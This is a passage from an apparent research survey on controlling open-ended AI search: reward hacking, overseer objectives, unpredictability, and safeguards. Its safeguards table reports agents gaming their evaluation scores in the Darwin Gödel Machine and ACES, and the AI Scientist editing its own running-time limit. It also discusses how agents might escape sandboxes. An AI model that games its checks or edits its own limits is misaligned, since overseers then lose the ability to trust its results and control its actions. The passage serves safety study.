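Dharna and colleagues argue that finding better proxies may not be enough, because an automated overseer that guards against reward hacking needs its own objective, which it or the system it oversees may also exploit. They draw on Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument to add that even a carefully specified objective can block discovery.

These are separate problems, and removing the objective helps mainly with the second, because somebody still has to judge whether the results are good. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also show that a search with a fixed score can still make discoveries if the score is checkable and the search preserves variety. Dharna and colleagues partly accept this, since they credit today's scientific successes to careful problem formulation and strong checks.

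A search without a stated goal may be harder to control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer wants, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, for example, but humans also pursue art and justice, and use birth control. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer tries to make the reward match the goal, but the incentive in an open-ended search is often only a guess about what will produce useful inventions, so the designer has less direct influence on the result. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's role to regulating an economy.

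Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it could sometimes be desirable for agents to depart from the search's incentives, since much of what people value comes from going beyond reproduction. This is a weak basis for optimism about AI, because agents could depart from their incentives in many ways people would not want. They leave open whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved, and offer few confident recommendations.

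Clune and Lehman co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not simply between two camps. A person can believe, without contradiction, that fixed objectives are easy to exploit and that doing without them makes behaviour harder to check.

Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. Let L(t, u) be the expected error of an observer who has seen the system's outputs up to time t and predicts its output at a later time u. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

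- Novelty: for any t and any later time u, there is a still later time v with L(t, v) > L(t, u).
- Learnability: for any t < u < v, L(u, v) < L(t, v).

An observer who stops watching the system will eventually find its outputs harder to predict, while one who keeps watching will get better at predicting them. A safety test at time t therefore may not cover what the system produces later. Outputs that are hard to predict aren't necessarily harmful, since an endless supply of new, harmless puzzles could satisfy both conditions.

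Sheth and colleagues contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting behaviour. That basis is often weak, as the CoastRunners boat showed, but researchers can at least inspect the reward before training and compare it with behaviour afterwards.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Some safeguards have been tried in systems that evolve programs or prompts:

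| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hide the evaluator from the agent | Gaming was less frequent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but one agent still gamed the score |
| Keep a record of every change | Researchers could trace how that agent had gamed the score |
| Show a judge the code without its comments | Stopped the false labels in ACES |
| Use a judge that compares responses | Harder to fool than a classifier in Rainbow Teaming |
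| Limit running time | The AI Scientist edited its own limit |

This evidence comes mostly from researchers' accounts of fixing particular problems, not from controlled comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. That is reassuring about these agents, but it is little evidence of how well the sandbox would contain one that tried to escape.

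Many proposals for open-ended systems have not yet been tested on such systems. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, limiting how much each output may differ from the last, and having lightweight monitors refer doubtful cases to stronger ones. The first two would restrict novelty directly. Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system, but these would need an objective too, the difficulty Dharna and colleagues raise. They consider the objection that such limits may be ineffective or remove the benefits of open-ended search, and reply that they want safety analysis before deployment, not broad limits on development.

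Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that could measure how much control is possible. One would copy a search partway through and continue each copy with different random choices, to see how far the results diverge. Another would require novelty search to find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. A harder version would require MAP-Elites to find good solutions for chosen cells of its archive without ever finding them for any in a forbidden set. These tests would show how much a given level of safety reduces discovery, at least in simulations where a failure does no harm. Sheth and colleagues still list safety benchmarks for open-ended systems among the work to be done.
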